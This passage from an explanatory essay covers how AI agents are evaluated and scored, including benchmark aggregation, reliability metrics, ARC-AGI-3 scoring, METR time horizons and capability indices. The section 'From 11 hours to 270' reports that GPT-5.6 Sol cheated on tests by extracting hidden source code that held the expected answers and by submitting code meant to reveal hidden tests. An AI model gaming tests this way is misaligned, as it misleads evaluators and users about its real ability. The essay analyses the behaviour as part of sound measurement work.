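At the Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its mixture. The method then averages each agent's scores, weighting each task by its share of the equilibrium mixture of tasks. If there are several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weights most evenly.

Balduzzi and colleagues first rescale each task so that the worst agent tested gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the four-task example, the equilibrium then puts about 41% of the weight on task 1, 20% each on tasks 2 and 3, and 19% on task 4. With these weights, all three agents tie at 0.41. If the designers added a copy of task 4, the two copies would share its 19% and nothing else would change.

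They applied the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, counting the human player as one of the agents. The human tied for first place with several learning algorithms, although some algorithms had much higher average scores. They concluded that the suite contains too many games that suit current algorithms and too few that test specifically human skills.

The tie is weak evidence that the human and the algorithms were equally good in general, because every agent with a positive weight at the equilibrium gets the same score by construction, as A, B and C did. The human's positive weight means only that no mixture of algorithms made the human redundant.

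Balduzzi and colleagues also acknowledge that the method takes control away from the user, who may have good reasons for caring about some tasks more than others. The method's results depend on which agents took part, since a game on which they all do equally well can't affect their order. The weights can also jump after a tiny change in the scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) adds that the equilibrium may use only a few tasks and waste the rest of the data. It also objects that designers can't give a task more weight by repeating it, because the method ignores copies.

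*Deviation Ratings* (2025), which develops another rating that copies can't affect, identifies Nash averaging as a generalised form of "maximal lotteries", an earlier method from voting theory for choosing among election candidates.

### Tasks as voters

The comparison with elections is useful in its own right. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat each task as a voter that ranks the models. An evaluator who distrusts the scales can then ignore the sizes of the scores and combine only the rankings. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every method of this kind has a defect. In Zhang and Hardt's version, no method can turn rankings on separate tasks into one overall ranking and meet all four of these conditions:

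- Non-dictatorship: no single task settles the overall order regardless of the others.
- Pareto efficiency: an agent that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the overall order of two agents depends only on their order on each task, and not on which other agents took part.
- Universality: the method works for every possible combination of rankings, with at least three tasks and three agents.

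Deciding each pair of agents by majority seems to satisfy the first three. Three tasks are enough to show what goes wrong:

| Task | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Z |
| 2 | Y | Z | X |
| 3 | Z | X | Y |

X beats Y on tasks 1 and 3, Y beats Z on tasks 1 and 2, and Z beats X on tasks 2 and 3. Each agent loses to another by two tasks to one, so majority comparisons don't produce a ranking.

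Many benchmarks avoid such cycles by ranking agents by win rate, the share of comparisons with other agents that each one wins. This breaks the independence condition. In an example from Zhang and Hardt, three models compete on nine tasks, and the first two tie with 10 wins each. A fourth model then joins and beats the first model on three tasks but never beats the second. The second now leads the first by 19 wins to 16, although neither model's performance on any task has changed. (Zhang and Hardt print 17, but the rankings they list give 16.)

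Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, found both problems in the results of HELM MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They treated metrics, rather than tasks, as the voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They found such cycles in 51 subjects, but they were searching for them, so this doesn't mean that most comparisons are cyclic. In 44 subjects, adding one model could reverse the order of two others. In world history, for example, adding the less accurate Llama-2 moved GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus.

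The theorem's conclusion may not hold if some combinations of rankings never occur. Gordienko and colleagues show that majority comparisons can't form a cycle if the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small and fast to large and accurate, so that each metric ranks models lower the further they are from the one it ranks first. This pattern held in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics that they tested, or 41%. Evaluators therefore can't assume the pattern, but they can check for it before relying on majority comparisons.

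### What the size of a score adds

Arrow's theorem applies only to methods that use rankings alone, whereas the mean also uses the distances between scores. If A's score on task 1 fell from 1,000 to 95, A would still rank first on that task, but its mean would drop from 260 to 34 and it would come last overall. Adding a new agent doesn't change the means of A, B and C, so the mean doesn't have the win-rate problem.

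In return, evaluators have to assume that scores on different tasks are comparable, in a sense that depends on the rule. For a mean, a gain of 10 points has to be worth the same on every task. For a geometric mean, doubling a score has to be worth the same on every task, and zero has to mean the same thing. For a median or a worst score, a 60 on one task has to count as better than a 50 on another. Human-normalised scores are meant to make tasks comparable, but the dispute over world records shows that they do so only relative to a chosen human. If evaluators rescale by the best and worst agents tested, as Nash averaging did for Atari, a new agent can change the comparison after all.

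Zhang and Hardt also measured how unstable such averages are. For seven benchmarks that average their scores, mostly tests of language models, they replaced some of the correct answers in each task with random ones. This brings the models' scores on that task closer together without changing their order, which has the same effect as giving the task less weight. They then searched for how many answers to replace in each task to change the overall ranking most.

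Benchmarks with more diverse tasks were less stable. On Zhang and Hardt's measure of diversity, 0 means all tasks rank the models identically and 1 means the rankings are as varied as random ones. The language benchmark GLUE had a diversity of 0.16, and the noise reversed the order of 11% of model pairs. The more varied OpenLLM leaderboard had a diversity of 0.82, and the noise reversed 54%. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and the share of reversed pairs was 0.96. For eleven benchmarks that use win rates, Zhang and Hardt added weaker models instead of noise. The correlation was lower, at 0.61, but in more than half of these benchmarks at least one model moved by half the length of the ranking or more.

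These are worst cases, and replacing 99% of a task's answers with noise practically deletes the task, so it can hardly be called an irrelevant change. But OpenLLM was unstable even when every task kept at least half of its answers. One model could still move by about 45 places in a ranking of 100.

The trade-off isn't a reason to avoid diverse suites. If the agents rank in the same order on every task, the weights can't change the overall ranking, and one task would have been enough. If the order differs between tasks, which agent is best overall depends on which tasks matter more. A ranking that changes with the weights is then a fair reflection of the results, and settling on one ranking would require a good argument for its weights.

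### Can the agent do it again?

An average success rate of 60% could come from an agent that always succeeds on 60% of its tasks, or from one that has a 60% chance on each. The first is much more useful to someone who can learn which tasks to give it. To tell them apart, evaluators repeat each task and report pass^k, the chance of succeeding k times out of k. If an agent succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimate is

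$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

which evaluators then average over tasks. The similar-looking pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts.

The pass^k estimate is very uncertain for a single task. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 attempts, for which the formula yields a pass^8 of 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row will all have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 17%. With 9 successes the estimate would have been 20%, and with 10, 100%. The formula is right on average, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks or many attempts.

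*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 tasks in retail, travel, insurance and office support, such as changing a booking under the company's rules, and repeated each task 20 times. A program checked whether the right records, and no others, had changed.

| Model | Average success | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
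| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Kimi-K3 was 9 points behind Opus 5 on average but 30 points behind on repeated success. If Opus 5 had a 66.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them 20 times in a row, far fewer than it did. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in particular tasks, which makes them easier to anticipate. They depend partly on the type of work. Opus 5 averaged 81% in retail but 50% in travel bookings, where GPT-5.4 averaged 68%, although the two models were only about a point apart overall, well within the margin of error.

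Qwen3.8-27B solved 89% of the tasks at least once. That figure is relevant for tasks such as writing code, if someone can test several attempts and keep the best, but it is misleading for refunds and bookings, where a failed attempt may already have changed the wrong record. Li and colleagues found that many failed attempts changed something and then ended normally, so nobody would have known to try again.

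A small gap between pass@k and pass^k isn't enough to show that an agent is reliable. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of one group of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 31% in all three (pass^3). In another group, both figures were 0, so there was no gap even though the model failed every attempt.

Benchmarks that record one run per task can't show whether an agent solves a task consistently. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) repeated tasks five times. Of the 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Tasks first recorded as successes tended to do worse when repeated, and those recorded as failures tended to do better, so the overall average hardly changed. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore compares agents task by task, and tests whether a change turns tasks that an agent solved only sometimes into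 tasks it solves every time.

### Success at what price?

Cost is harder to combine with success, because the two have no common scale. On the Open Agent Leaderboard, the cost per solved task was about eleven times as high for the top agent (73% solved, at $8.54 per task) as for one using Gemini 3 Pro (62%, at $0.66). But that measure treats failures as harmless apart from the money spent on them. If a solved task is worth V dollars and a failed one does D dollars of damage, the expensive agent is the better choice when

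$$0.73V - 0.27D - 8.54 > 0.62V - 0.38D - 0.66$$

which simplifies to V + D > $72. A company would sensibly use the cheap agent to sort photographs and the expensive one to settle insurance claims.

Since users differ in V and D, evaluators can leave the choice to them by plotting success against cost and marking the agents that no other agent beats on both. *UnityBench-Mini3D* does this, but warns that neighbouring points may not be statistically distinguishable. Treating cost as another voter is riskier. In the formal-logic cycle, two of the three metrics were speed and brevity, so a model could win a majority without being accurate. Costs can also vary between attempts at the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures this variation separately from variation in whether the agent succeeds and in the steps it takes, because unpredictable costs make budgeting harder.

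Testing reliability also takes a lot of work for the evaluator. Li and colleagues' design requires 10,140 attempts per model. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) points out that a well-chosen subset of tasks can rank agents correctly even if it misjudges their scores. A correct ranking is enough to choose between two agents, but deciding whether either is reliable enough to use requires accurate scores.

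For that decision, *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting a minimum for each measure before testing and reporting the measures separately instead of combining them. A high score on one measure then can't make up for a score below the minimum on another, but the outcome depends heavily on where the evaluator sets the minimums. In the four-task example, only C would pass with a minimum of 50 on every task, and no agent would pass with a minimum of 80.

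## In what unit should an agent's performance be measured?

A minimum score of 50 on every task is useful only if 50 means about the same thing on each. Some evaluators therefore use measures people already understand, such as the number of actions a task takes, the hours a skilled person would need to do it, or whether a paying client would accept the result.

A familiar unit can still mislead people who assume that it always stands for the same amount of improvement. In *General capability*, Lewis (2026) points out that one more degree Celsius is always the same amount hotter, but no known measure of AI has a unit that works this way. Without one, he argues, nobody can establish that a model was a "big leap" or that progress is exponential. Ranking two agents doesn't require such a unit, just as a thermometer with unevenly spaced marks still shows which of two days was warmer.

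### Actions, compared with a person's

Nobody can compute Chollet's measure of how efficiently a system acquires skills. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, instead counts the actions an agent needs to finish a game it has never seen in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The benchmark has 135 small games, 110 of them private. On each turn the agent receives a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and either presses a key, clicks on a cell or undoes its last move. The game changes only when the agent acts. Nobody tells the agent the rules or the goal. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones.

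For each level that an agent finishes, evaluators divide a human baseline by the agent's number of actions and square the result. They then combine the levels into a score for the game:

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2\right) \qquad E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\,S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

Here h is the human baseline for level l and a is the number of actions the agent takes. The game has n levels, the agent finishes the first k of them, and unfinished levels score 0. Level 5 counts five times as much as level 1, because an agent may get through the first level partly by luck. The first term in the formula for E caps the game's score at the weighted share of levels finished, so very fast play in early levels can't make up for leaving later levels unfinished. The benchmark score is the plain average over all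 games.

The designers square the ratio because a plain ratio would give an agent half the credit for taking twice as many actions as a person. They let a level earn slightly more than 100% so that one slow level doesn't lower the score of an otherwise excellent game too much. The 115% limit keeps a single exploit, such as finishing a 20-action level in two actions, from dominating the result.

The formula for S above follows ARC Prize's official documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, which caps each level's score at 1.15. Banwait (2026) gives the same formula in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*. The text of the ARC-AGI-3 paper also gives 115% as the maximum, but its printed formula applies the cap before squaring, which allows 1.15², or about 132%. Suppose the human baseline is 10 actions on each of five levels, and an agent takes 8 actions on each of the first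 four and 20 on the last. The agent scores 85% under the documentation's formula and 96.5% under the paper's printed formula.

### Slow and finished, or fast and stuck?

Four imaginary agents play the same five-level game, again with a human baseline of 10 actions per level. The last column leaves out the squaring.

| Agent | Levels finished | Actions on each | Score | Score without squaring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
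| P | 5 | 20 | 25% | 50% |
| Q | 3 | 10 | 40% | 40% |
| R | 5 | 15 | 44% | 67% |
| S | 4 | 10 | 67% | 67% |

P finishes the whole game and scores 25%, since every level earns (10/20)². Q stops after three levels and scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. To match Q's score, P would have to average about 15.8 actions per level.

This order is defensible if every action is expensive or dangerous, as in a laboratory where each experiment uses up a rare sample. It is much harder to defend as a ranking of how well the agents understood the game. Only P got through the later levels, which the designers weight more heavily because they require an agent to combine everything it has learned. P is also very unlikely to have got through them by acting at random, since random play in the designers' automated tests couldn't beat any level after the first, even in a million steps.

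Q may not even have used fewer actions per finished level than P. Evaluators stop an agent once it has used five times the human baseline on a level, so Q could have used 50 actions failing at level 4. Its total would then be 80 actions for three finished levels, or about 27 per level, compared with P's 20. Those 50 actions don't affect Q's score, because an unfinished level scores 0 however many actions the agent took.

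The designers introduced this cut-off to save money. They expect it to make almost no difference, since a level that takes more than five times the baseline would earn less than 4% anyway. But the levels come in sequence, so an agent stopped on one level presumably loses the later ones too. An agent that spent 60 actions exploring level 1 and then played the other four levels at human speed would score about 93% without the cut-off and zero with it.

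### Whose actions set the baseline?

The human baseline comes from members of the public who played each game once at a test centre in San Francisco. At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten players, according to The Decoder, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains why the foundation changed both rules. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to achieve, so a baseline set by an unusually quick player rewarded luck. The new baseline is the median player on each level, or the slower of the two middle players if the number of players is even.

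If the second-best player took 8 actions on a level and the median player took 12, an agent that takes 16 scores 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. ARC Prize reports that the two changes together raised scores by half a percentage point. But the leading models scored below 1% at release, so even doubling their scores would have added less than a point. The small increase therefore doesn't show how much the choice of rule matters for stronger agents.

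ARC Prize also says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people finished each game, out of a panel of usually about ten. In the 25 public games, players finished in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, while only 2 of 12 finished another. The median for each level covers only the players who completed it, so the baseline for the last level of that second game comes from two people. An agent that scores 100% has done considerably better than a typical visitor to the test centre.

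The testers' pay may also have affected the baseline. They received about $130 for a 90-minute session and $5 for every game they solved, but nothing for using fewer actions. That gave them a reason to try things quickly rather than stop to think. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

Agents can think for as long as their developers will pay, because reasoning and tool calls don't count as actions. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes extensive use of this. Its harness has a language model write a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness checks the program against everything the agent has seen and uses it to search for a plan, without taking any actions in the game. It then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction is wrong. With Claude Fable 5, the agent finished all 25 public games using 57% as many actions as the human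 baseline.

Whoever pays for an agent's computing would want to know how much its reasoning cost, and the official leaderboard plots cost against score. The foundation's Kaggle competition also limits computation. According to Banwait, each entry gets nine hours on a single graphics processor to play every game.

The score becomes less informative once agents pass the human level. In the Schema result, the agent needed fewer actions than the human baseline in every game, yet scored 99.2%. It presumably used more actions than the median person on a few levels, and its large savings elsewhere counted only up to 115%. An agent that merely matched the median person on every level would score 100%, despite using far more actions in total. These were public games, which developers can study, so ARC Prize doesn't accept such results as evidence of general intelligence. But the private games use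 the same formula, which can't distinguish between agents that all need fewer actions than people. Evaluators could still compare these agents by their raw action counts, or against the designers' estimates of the fewest actions that a player who already knew the rules would need.

### Hours of human work

An action in a puzzle game has no obvious equivalent in software engineering. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

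METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, with an average of about five years' experience, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their times, counting only successful attempts. For some tasks METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates. It then gives an agent about six attempts at each task and fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time. One way to write such a curve is

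$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^k}$$

where t is the human time, h is the 50% horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. An 80% chance requires (t/h) to the power of k to equal 1/4. If h is 8 hours and k is 1, the 80% horizon is therefore 2 hours. If k is 0.5, it is only 30 minutes. Two agents with the same 50% horizon can therefore differ greatly in how much work someone could safely leave to them.

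An "8-hour horizon" refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The horizon's 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chances on individual tasks of that length can vary widely. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

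The unit is easier to interpret than a percentage. A reader can't interpret a 60% success rate without knowing the tasks, but can understand "half of the tasks that take a professional two hours" without having seen the suite. The scale also doesn't end at human level. Human time serves only to order the tasks by difficulty, so an agent's score can keep rising for as long as METR can find longer tasks.

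### The supply of long tasks

METR has been running out of long tasks. For version 1.1 of its suite, METR (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take at least 8 hours from 14 to 31. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable. If an agent succeeds at most of the longest tasks, few results show where its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends largely on the assumed shape of the curve.

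At that point, statistical choices that hardly mattered before start to matter. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent language models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on those for earlier models.

Adding longer tasks takes a lot of skilled labour. Timing five people on a task that takes a month of full-time work, about 160 hours, would require 800 hours for one point on the scale. Some would probably give up, and METR's average leaves out failed attempts. If those who succeed are also the fastest workers, the average will understate how long the task takes a typical professional.

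In November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the new suite includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

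These tests are useful but hard to place on a scale of hours. A person with ten years of practice may recognise a bad philosophical argument in five minutes. The task would count as very short, although most people couldn't do it in any amount of time.

### From 11 hours to 270

A time horizon also depends on what counts as success. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in its standard harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others it submitted intermediate work with code designed to reveal the hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

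| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos by the usual rule. GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was nearly seven working weeks by the last rule.

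The results vary so much because the suite has so few long tasks that a handful of them can move the whole curve. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 57% (4 out of 7) if the evaluator excludes the attempts that involved cheating. The first rule suggests a horizon below 16 hours, and the other two suggest one above it.

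Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a user who wants work done as instructed, but it probably underestimates ability, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out could bias the result by removing likely failures, because an agent may cheat mostly on tasks it can't do. It also left METR with no data on several informative long tasks. Counting cheating as success measures only whether the agent can get a passing grade.

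METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It concluded from GPT-5.6 Sol's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of other leading models. It also noted that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the long tasks would be more informative than any rescoring of the old attempts.

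### Does every doubling count the same?

The time horizon has doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America, and people often treat each doubling as an equal step in capability. If the steps were equal, the time horizon would be the kind of scale that Lewis says is missing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested whether they are equal, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, and instead estimated the shape of that relationship from the data.

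The line was nearly straight for most lengths but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 30 minutes was hardly more difficult for AI systems than one that takes 2 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A small improvement could also move a model a long way along the scale if its true horizon lies in the flat range.

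The horizon also depends on which humans are timed. METR's professionals start with little or no knowledge of the project, much like a new employee or a freelancer. If people who already knew the code could do every task in a third of the time, using their times instead would cut every horizon to a third, but the ranking of agents and the doubling time would stay the same.

The trend would change if familiarity saved a larger share of the time on long tasks than on short ones. Say newcomers need 1 hour for one task and 16 hours for another, while insiders need 30 minutes and 4 hours. If an agent's horizon rises from the first task to the second in 16 months, it doubles four times on the newcomers' scale, or once every 4 months, but only three times on the insiders' scale, or once every 5.3 months.

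METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, since they are self-contained and a program can check the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when evaluators judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this gap is large and growing. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their internal use of AI, where agents complete much shorter research tasks than forecasts based on METR's chart predict. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on real work at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts implied. This is good evidence against treating hours on a benchmark as hours of real work. It is weaker evidence against using the horizon to compare models,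 because a model could lead on both kinds of work even if its horizon were ten times as long on one as on the other.

### Work that a client would accept

Two benchmarks from 2025 compare agents with professionals on work that somebody would normally pay for. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Experienced professionals based the tasks on their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan, and supplied a finished version of each. An expert in the same occupation compares the agent's work with the professional's, without knowing which is which, and prefers one or calls a tie. The agent's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties.

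Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch, with 47.6% on a subset of 220 tasks. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 that December. It is tempting to read 50% as the human level, but the right threshold depends on how often the experts call a tie. If they do so in a share τ of comparisons, an agent exactly as good as the professionals wins half of the rest, for a score of

$$\tau + \frac{1 - \tau}{2} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

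With 10% ties this is 55%, and with 40% ties it is 70%.

GDPval counts a win on a cheap task as much as a win on an expensive one, so despite its name, its score doesn't measure dollars. The score also doesn't reflect how badly an agent loses. A report that loses because of an ugly table, which takes a few minutes to fix, counts the same as a care plan that loses because of a dose that could kill a patient.

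The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animination and data analysis. Each comes with the client's brief, the necessary files and the work that a paid freelancer delivered. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects accepted. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, reached 2.5%, or six projects. Models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the early results from both benchmarks are not a good guide to current agents.

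GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both compared agents with paid professionals at almost the same time, yet the best score was nearly 50% on GDPval and below 3% on the Remote Labor Index. The Remote Labor Index projects are often much longer and involve formats such as video and 3D models, whereas a typical GDPval task has a complete brief and ends in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. The Remote Labor Index also gives no partial credit, so an almost finished animation earns nothing. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that an agent is "as good as a professional" unless the work is described too.

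The Remote Labor Index also adds up what clients paid for the projects an agent completed. This can give a very different impression from the automation rate. An agent that completes nine $50 logos but fails at a $5,000 building design has automated 90% of the projects and 8% of the value. Prices reflect what clients want, so the evaluator doesn't have to invent weights. But they also reflect where the freelancer lives and how many others offer the same service. If a freelancer in a cheaper city had made the same designs, an agent would be credited with less value for identical work.

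An agent's win rate in GDPval also depends on which professionals it is compared with. Replacing the experienced professionals with recent graduates would raise every agent's rate without any change in the agents.

Once agents are consistently better than the professionals, both percentages approach 100% and no longer distinguish one agent from another. A narrow win in GDPval counts the same as an overwhelming one. Evaluators can then compare agents directly with each other, as the Remote Labor Index does with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The ratings still show gaps between agents, but they don't have an obvious meaning in terms of human work.

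Money seems to avoid this limit, since an agent in Vending-Bench can always earn more, but the value of real work depends on who else can do it. If agents could produce a $600 design for $6, few clients would keep paying $600, and the old price would no longer show what another design was worth to them. An evaluator who kept using the old price would measure how much human labour the agent replaces, which is useful for studying jobs but can greatly overstate what the agent could earn.

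## Is there one general ability for a single score to capture?

Dollars, hours and win rates each reduce an agent's results to one number. That loses little if the agents that do best on one kind of task also do best on the others, since a buyer could then choose the agent with the highest overall score for almost any job. If strengths in different areas are unrelated, that agent might be excellent at mathematics but unable to book a flight. Psychologists have studied whether people's abilities are related in this way for more than a century, and AI researchers have borrowed two of their methods, factor analysis and item response theory.

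### Factor analysis in a small example

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. He attributed this to a general ability, which psychologists now call g. Factor analysis is a way of checking how well such an idea fits the data. In its simplest form, it assumes that agent i's score on test j is

$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j\, g_i + e_{ij}$$

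once the evaluator has rescaled every test to have the same average and spread. Here g is the agent's level on the common factor, and λ, the test's loading, is how strongly the test depends on that factor. The last term, e, covers everything else, such as luck and skills that only this test needs. If those leftovers are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 give a correlation of 0.72. The square of a loading is the share of the variation in that test's scores that the factor explains, or 81% and 64% here.

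Principal component analysis is a close relative. It finds the weighted sum of the tests that accounts for as much of the variation as possible, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much as possible of the rest. Suppose agents take four tests, in maths, science, web browsing and running a shop:

| Correlations between the tests | First component | Second component |
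|---|---|---|
| 0.7 between every pair | 77.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.7 between maths and science and between browsing and shop, otherwise 0 | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 0 between every pair | 25% | 25% |

One number describes the agents well in the first row. In the second, an agent good only at maths and science would get the same average score as one good only at browsing and running the shop. The last row shows that the first component's share of the variation can be misleading when there are few tests. Its share is 25% even with four unrelated tests, and would be 20% with five.

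### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Factor analysis works best on a table without many gaps, but nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers, copes better with gaps. It places each test-taker's ability, θ, and each question's difficulty, b, on the same scale, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is

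$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

where a sets how steeply the chance rises with ability. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is one half.

The same curve can describe scores on whole benchmarks. Suppose three imaginary models take two benchmarks, both with a slope of 1:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | 27% | 1 |
| Q | not tested | 73% | 3 |
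| R | 88% | not tested | 2 |

If benchmark 1 has a difficulty of 0, P's 73% corresponds to an ability of 1. P's 27% on benchmark 2 then puts that benchmark's difficulty at 2, and Q's 73% on it gives Q an ability of 3. Q therefore ranks above R, although R has the higher raw score and the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The curve also predicts that Q would score 95% on benchmark 1.

That prediction assumes both benchmarks draw on the same ability. If benchmark 1 tests maths and benchmark 2 tests web browsing, Q might be very bad at maths, and the table would not show it.

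### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI uses this approach to combine 41 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which fits every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at the same time, so nobody has to decide by hand which benchmarks are hard. A model needs scores on at least four benchmarks to get an ECI. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150.

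The fit is least certain for the newest benchmarks. If almost every model scores near zero, the scores lie on the flat part of the curve, where a hard benchmark and an extremely hard one look much the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* states that the method likely overestimates the difficulty of such benchmarks somewhat.

According to Epoch AI, the highest ECI has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning improved by 6 points a year. When the index was new, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. By that ratio, 14 points a year means the horizon doubles every 4.3 months, close to the four months that others have estimated from the horizon itself.

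Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra took the lead with 166 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1 and four more than GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since moved to the top. Gaps of a point or two mean little. In Epoch AI's figures from before Astra's release, Claude Fable 5 had 162.5 points (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8), and three other models were within 1.5 points of it. The index can't rank those four, but it clearly separates them from GPT-5.

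Epoch AI also holds that a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis's doubts about units of capability apply here too. In *General capability*, he objects that the spacing of the points, as with IQ, comes from the assumptions of the statistical model. Stretching the top half of the scale, and the curves to match, would leave the predicted benchmark scores exactly the same but could turn a steady trend into an accelerating one.

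### How much does one factor explain?

A model's ECI matches its scores on individual benchmarks very well, which would not be the case if the benchmarks measured unrelated abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a principal component analysis of the data behind the index, in which the first component captured about half the variance. That component's main weights were all positive and similar in size, from 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

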